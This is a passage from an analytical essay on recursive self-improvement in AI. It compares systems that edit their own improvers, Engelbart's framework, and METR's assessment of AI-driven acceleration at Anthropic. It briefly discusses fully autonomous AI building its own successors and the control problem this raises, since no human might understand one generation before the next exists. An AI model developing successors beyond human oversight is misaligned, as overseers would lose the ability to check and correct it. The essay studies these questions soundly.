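A system meant to improve its improver repeatedly needs a schedule for revising it, because judging an improver takes several rounds of the work it controls. MetaSkill-Evolve revises the *meta-skill* that guides its improver less often than its task skills. If it revised the meta-skill after every ten updates to its task skills, for example, it would try only 20 versions of its improver over 200 updates, but it would have ten results by which to judge each. Changing the meta-skill puts the system on at least rung 3, and on rung 4 if the meta-skill also guides its own revision.

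AIDE², from the company Weco, has an outer agent that rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that hold up on separate benchmarks. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* groups it with systems in which the author of the changes stays the same throughout. By that description, AIDE² is on rung 2, because the inner agent gets better but its improver does not. It is a little unusual because the inner agent does research, which is how people improve AI systems. If the inner agent could also rewrite the outer agent, its gains could feed back into the improver.

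Hyperagents provides the most useful evidence on repetition, and it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues let transferred hyperagents and the original one continue to edit themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. The transferred ones reached a median of 0.640 and the original 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents had been far ahead when neither they nor the original could change, but the original nearly caught up once both could.

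This suggests that the earlier runs gave the improver a useful head start. Zhang and colleagues report that the transferred hyperagents progressed faster, which they take as a sign that improvements can accumulate across runs. But the frozen transferred improver had already reached 0.63 in 50 rounds, and the version that could edit itself scored only 0.01 higher after 200. These scores are little evidence that its improver was still getting better.

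There may have been little left to gain. Zhang and colleagues point out that improvements get harder as scores rise, and ProofAutoGrader scored only 0.670 on the same test. A frozen language model also limits what any code around it can achieve, and the system worked on a fixed set of tasks. Its improver could therefore have kept improving with little effect on the results.

Separating these explanations would take several same-start comparisons. For example, researchers could freeze the improvers from rounds 25, 50, 75 and 100 of one run and give each 50 rounds to improve the same agent on a new task. If each improver did better than the one before it, that would be evidence of repeated gains, even if progress in the original run had slowed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 50-round run on mathematics grading uses about 22 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes),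 so five runs for each of the four improvers would use about 440 million. The logs of their runs are public, which should make the experiment easier.

STOP, the DGM, MetaSkill-Evolve and Hyperagents can all edit at least part of their improver, while AIDE² improves an agent from outside. Transferring the improver alone gave direct evidence that Hyperagents had produced a better one, at least for an agent that began with a badly formatted answer. The DGM's evidence is less direct, because its evolving improver had a larger budget and nobody compared the final improver with the original on the same agent. Neither the DGM nor Hyperagents has been shown to get repeatedly better at improving. Zhang and colleagues say that the Hyperagents results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

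## Does an AI laboratory that builds AI with AI qualify?

An AI laboratory qualifies as a recursively self-improving system if the models it has already built make it better at building the next ones. Anthropic probably meets this standard, although outsiders cannot see most of the best evidence. Its AI could not do the same without people, who still choose the goals and the problems.

Hyperagents is a single program, so it is clear what has to improve. A laboratory combines employees, computers, code and several generations of models, which all change at once. Yampolskiy called improvement by such mixtures "indirect" recursion.

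### Engelbart's three activities

Engelbart, who imagined teams building tools that help them build better tools, described organisations in a way that does not depend on software editing itself. He called an organisation's ordinary work its A activity. B activity improves how the organisation does A, and C activity improves how it does B. In a hospital, treating patients is A, and introducing a checklist that prevents mistakes in surgery is B. The hospital might then find that its checklists fail whenever surgeons had no part in writing them, and changing how it introduces every new procedure would be C.

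A activity corresponds to the agent's work and B activity to the improver's. Successful C activity is a meta-level change that makes the improver better. The same-start comparison also applies, since the hospital could introduce its next checklist the old way on one ward and the new way on a similar ward, then count the mistakes on each.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains a good example of C activity in a laboratory. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude had written most of it. People could not review it all quickly enough, so a version of Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. Writing code to train the next model is B activity, but introducing the automated reviewer is C activity because it changes how the laboratory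 checks all its later work. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website.

By this standard the hospital qualifies too, because it has improved its improver. Well-run organisations did this long before anyone spoke of recursive self-improvement. A laboratory differs because its product can do B and C work. A better Claude can write better training code and find more of the bugs in it, whereas patients who recover faster don't write better checklists for the hospital.

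The answer also depends on whether the "self" includes the engineers. Luo and colleagues don't count an outside designer's growing expertise as recursion. A training method that Anthropic's engineers invent without AI therefore doesn't count if the system is Claude, but it does if the system is Anthropic, because the engineers are then part of it. The claim that "AI is improving itself" is about Claude, so evidence of gains across the whole company supports it only to the extent that the AI produced them.

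### Autonomy as a rival criterion

Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that its own models cannot yet do this. Forethought's inclusive usage even covers cases in which people still do almost all of the work. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu treats autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how far a system closes the improvement loop.

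The best argument for requiring full autonomy is that any work left to people limits the pace. If people do 10 per cent of the work of building a model, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole job at most tenfold. Without human work, this limit disappears, and Anthropic expects that available computing power would then set the pace. Full autonomy also raises a sharper question of control than partial automation does, because nobody would need to understand one generation before the next existed.

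An AI doing 99 per cent of the work could already speed up development enormously. Going from 99 to 100 per cent may matter a great deal for control, but it is weak evidence that the laboratory is getting better at improving its models.

Anthropic thinks that people are still better at research taste, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust, and recognising when an approach has failed. To measure Claude's progress, it collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. By this judgement, Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of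 the time in April 2026.

These moments favour the models, because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The test shows that models are getting better at spotting mistakes, but not that they could run a research programme.

### When autonomy and improvement come apart

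An AI can work autonomously without getting better at improving anything. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

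People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents proposed and ran every experiment. Despite this autonomy, the agents finished with the same abilities and way of doing research they started with. The method they found also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. A better way of supervising models could eventually improve Claude's training, but that would happen later and need its own evidence.

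Even an AI that designs and trains its successor without any help might not produce one that is better at improving AI. The successor could be better at diagnosing illnesses but no better at designing AI. This would meet Anthropic's definition as worded, because the definition requires the AI to be able to build a successor but does not say what the successor must be better at. If each successor then built another of the same kind, the process could run for years without people and without any gain in the ability to improve AI.

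In the reverse case, an improver gets better while people stay in charge. Lenat went through Eurisko's results about every 12 hours, but the program still learned rules that changed how it made later rules. More recently, Anthropic has given each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asked the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

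This is close to a same-start comparison of successive models as improvers, since every model begins with the same code. Later models clearly did better, although Anthropic does not say whether they all had the same time and computation. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against expecting real training runs to become 52 times as fast. The test covers one narrow task, and people set the goal and the measure of success in advance. Within those limits, it is evidence that later models are better improvers, though not autonomous ones.

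A definition that requires full autonomy would therefore exclude some systems whose improvers get better and could include others whose improvers never do. People who worry about losing control have good reason to track autonomy, but they need to measure it separately from whether the improver gets better.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about a laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased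 models, records of training computation and headcount, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measurement compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

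The result depends on which models the calculation includes. Anthropic's own report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower number may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration was catching up.

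METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the company used to make 100 units of progress a year and now makes 200, AI would account for about 80 of the extra 100, and other causes for the rest. METR thinks those other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

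Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally.

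The two numbers can be consistent. If AI makes half of the work of improving a model 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for long experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the company improves its models only about 1.85 times as fast.

In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had worked in the other direction, starting from the eightfold rise in merged code. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

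METR's measurement is an own-start comparison, because it compares the company's recent progress with its own earlier progress from a different starting point. It shows that the laboratory's improvement got faster, but more than the laboratory's models changed between 2024 and October 2026. The claim that Claude made Anthropic a better improver therefore depends on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration. The index may also exaggerate the gain, since it favours tasks whose results are easy to check. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

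Readers cannot check the evidence for themselves because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others a roadmap for going faster.

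That concern is reasonable, but it leaves METR's independence as the main reason to trust the result. In METR's favour, it has also criticised Anthropic. On the same day, it published a review of the company's August risk report, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its finding that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

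Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. McCandlish's statement also reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's AI therefore does not meet the company's definition of recursive self-improvement, even if the laboratory meets the definition that requires a better improver.

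### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, responded to the study the following week in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was speaking for himself, though OpenAI is also trying to build an automated AI researcher.

Ball distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In *weak recursion*, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers write software with software. In *strong recursion*, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. Ball thinks this has never happened. He considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic, but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in that study or in what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed.

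Ball gives two reasons. First, METR found faster improvement on "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that human researchers usually do the specifying, following objectives that managers and executives set. Second, he points out that computing power is not used only for training. Anthropic's AI agents write software, design experiments and analyse results on *inference* computing, the computation that runs a finished model, and every leading laboratory has greatly expanded this since METR's baseline period.

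The first reason partly misses METR's point. "Well-specified" describes the tasks on which the finished models improved, which are the kind the index can measure, not the work that AI did in developing those models. Ball's conclusion still holds, because METR learned separately that AI mostly assists people.

His point about inference matters more to whether the improver got better. If Anthropic doubled its pace by running far more agents, it may have achieved more improvement without getting any better at producing it. METR's finding about training computation does not rule this out.

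Ball's two categories also fail to separate some very different cases. Weak recursion covers everything from a blacksmith's iron hammer to a laboratory in which AI does 99 per cent of the work, as long as the AI does not plan and carry out the whole job. It applies whether or not each generation makes the next gain easier. A laboratory can therefore go far beyond the ordinary use of tools without approaching strong recursion, and Ball allows that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen.

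The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same study very differently in his newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. A few days before the study, Anthropic had disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might cross that threshold imminently.

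Mowshowitz has some support from METR, whose team saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But METR says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that it has no confidence in its present assessment.

The extrapolation also assumes that faster progress will lead to full autonomy, which it may not. A company might improve its models four times as fast as in 2024 while people still choose every research direction. Todd's figures are more relevant because they track how much of the work Claude leads. Even so, the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over, as the test of researchers' strong choices suggests. Ball is right about the situation in October 2026, though Mowshowitz may still be right about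 2027.

### Whose work makes the next gain cheaper?

Recording human and machine work separately, as Sunehag recommends, would make the disagreement easier to settle. For a laboratory, the question is whether each generation of models reduces the work needed for the next comparable gain, and whether that saves human work, machine work or both.

Suppose two laboratories each build three new models, and every new model improves on the previous one by the same amount. The table shows human work in person-years and machine work (computation for agents, experiments and training) in units that each cost as much as one person-year.

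| Model | Laboratory 1, human work | Laboratory 1, machine work | Laboratory 2, human work | Laboratory 2, machine work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 75 | 80 | 20 |
| Fourth | 25 | 225 | 64 | 16 |

Laboratory 1 quickly automates its work, cutting the human share from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, so it is far ahead on a scale of autonomy. But the total cost of an equal gain stays at 125 for the third model and then doubles to 250. In Laboratory 2, people do 80 per cent of the work throughout, and each gain costs a fifth less than the one before. Laboratory 2 is getting better at improving its models without becoming more autonomous.

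The result for Laboratory 1 depends on the price of computation. If a unit of machine work cost a tenth as much, the laboratory's totals would be 102.5, 57.5 and 47.5, and each gain would appear to cost less than the last, even though its methods were the same. In Laboratory 2 both human and machine work fall, so its gains get cheaper whatever the price of computation. Counting the two kinds of work separately therefore gives a clear answer when one falls and the other does not rise. When human work falls and machine work rises, separate counts at least show that the result depends on their relative price.

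Separate accounts of human and machine work also help define the boundary of the "self". If only the human work needed for a given gain falls, the AI may be replacing people without getting more efficient. If the machine work falls too, the laboratory needs less computation for the same gain, though the accounts don't show whether the people or the models found the saving.

A same-start comparison could separate the two. Suppose a laboratory has a list of projects, each meant to cut the cost of training a particular model by 5 per cent. It randomly assigns each project to a team using last year's Claude or a team using this year's. Every team gets the same starting code and the same limit on experiments, and the laboratory records the hours and computation each team uses to reach the goal. If the teams with the newer model need less of both, the newer model has made the laboratory a better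 improver. Differences in the engineers' skill would tend to even out over enough projects.

Measured work would also be better evidence than opinion polls. In its June report, Anthropic cites research by METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. One drawback of the experiment is that half of the teams would have to use an older model during a race with other companies. It would also cover only projects with a fixed goal, and would miss the choice of which projects to attempt, where Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage.

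Some of the figures for such accounts already exist. METR had access to data on headcount, the attribution of progress to particular staff, training computation, and spending on AI agents over time. Because of the redactions, an outsider probably could not assemble the accounts from the public version. McCandlish said in his statement that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress within weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. To let readers test Ball's objection about inference, that analysis would need to include the human and machine work behind each gain as well as the rate of progress.
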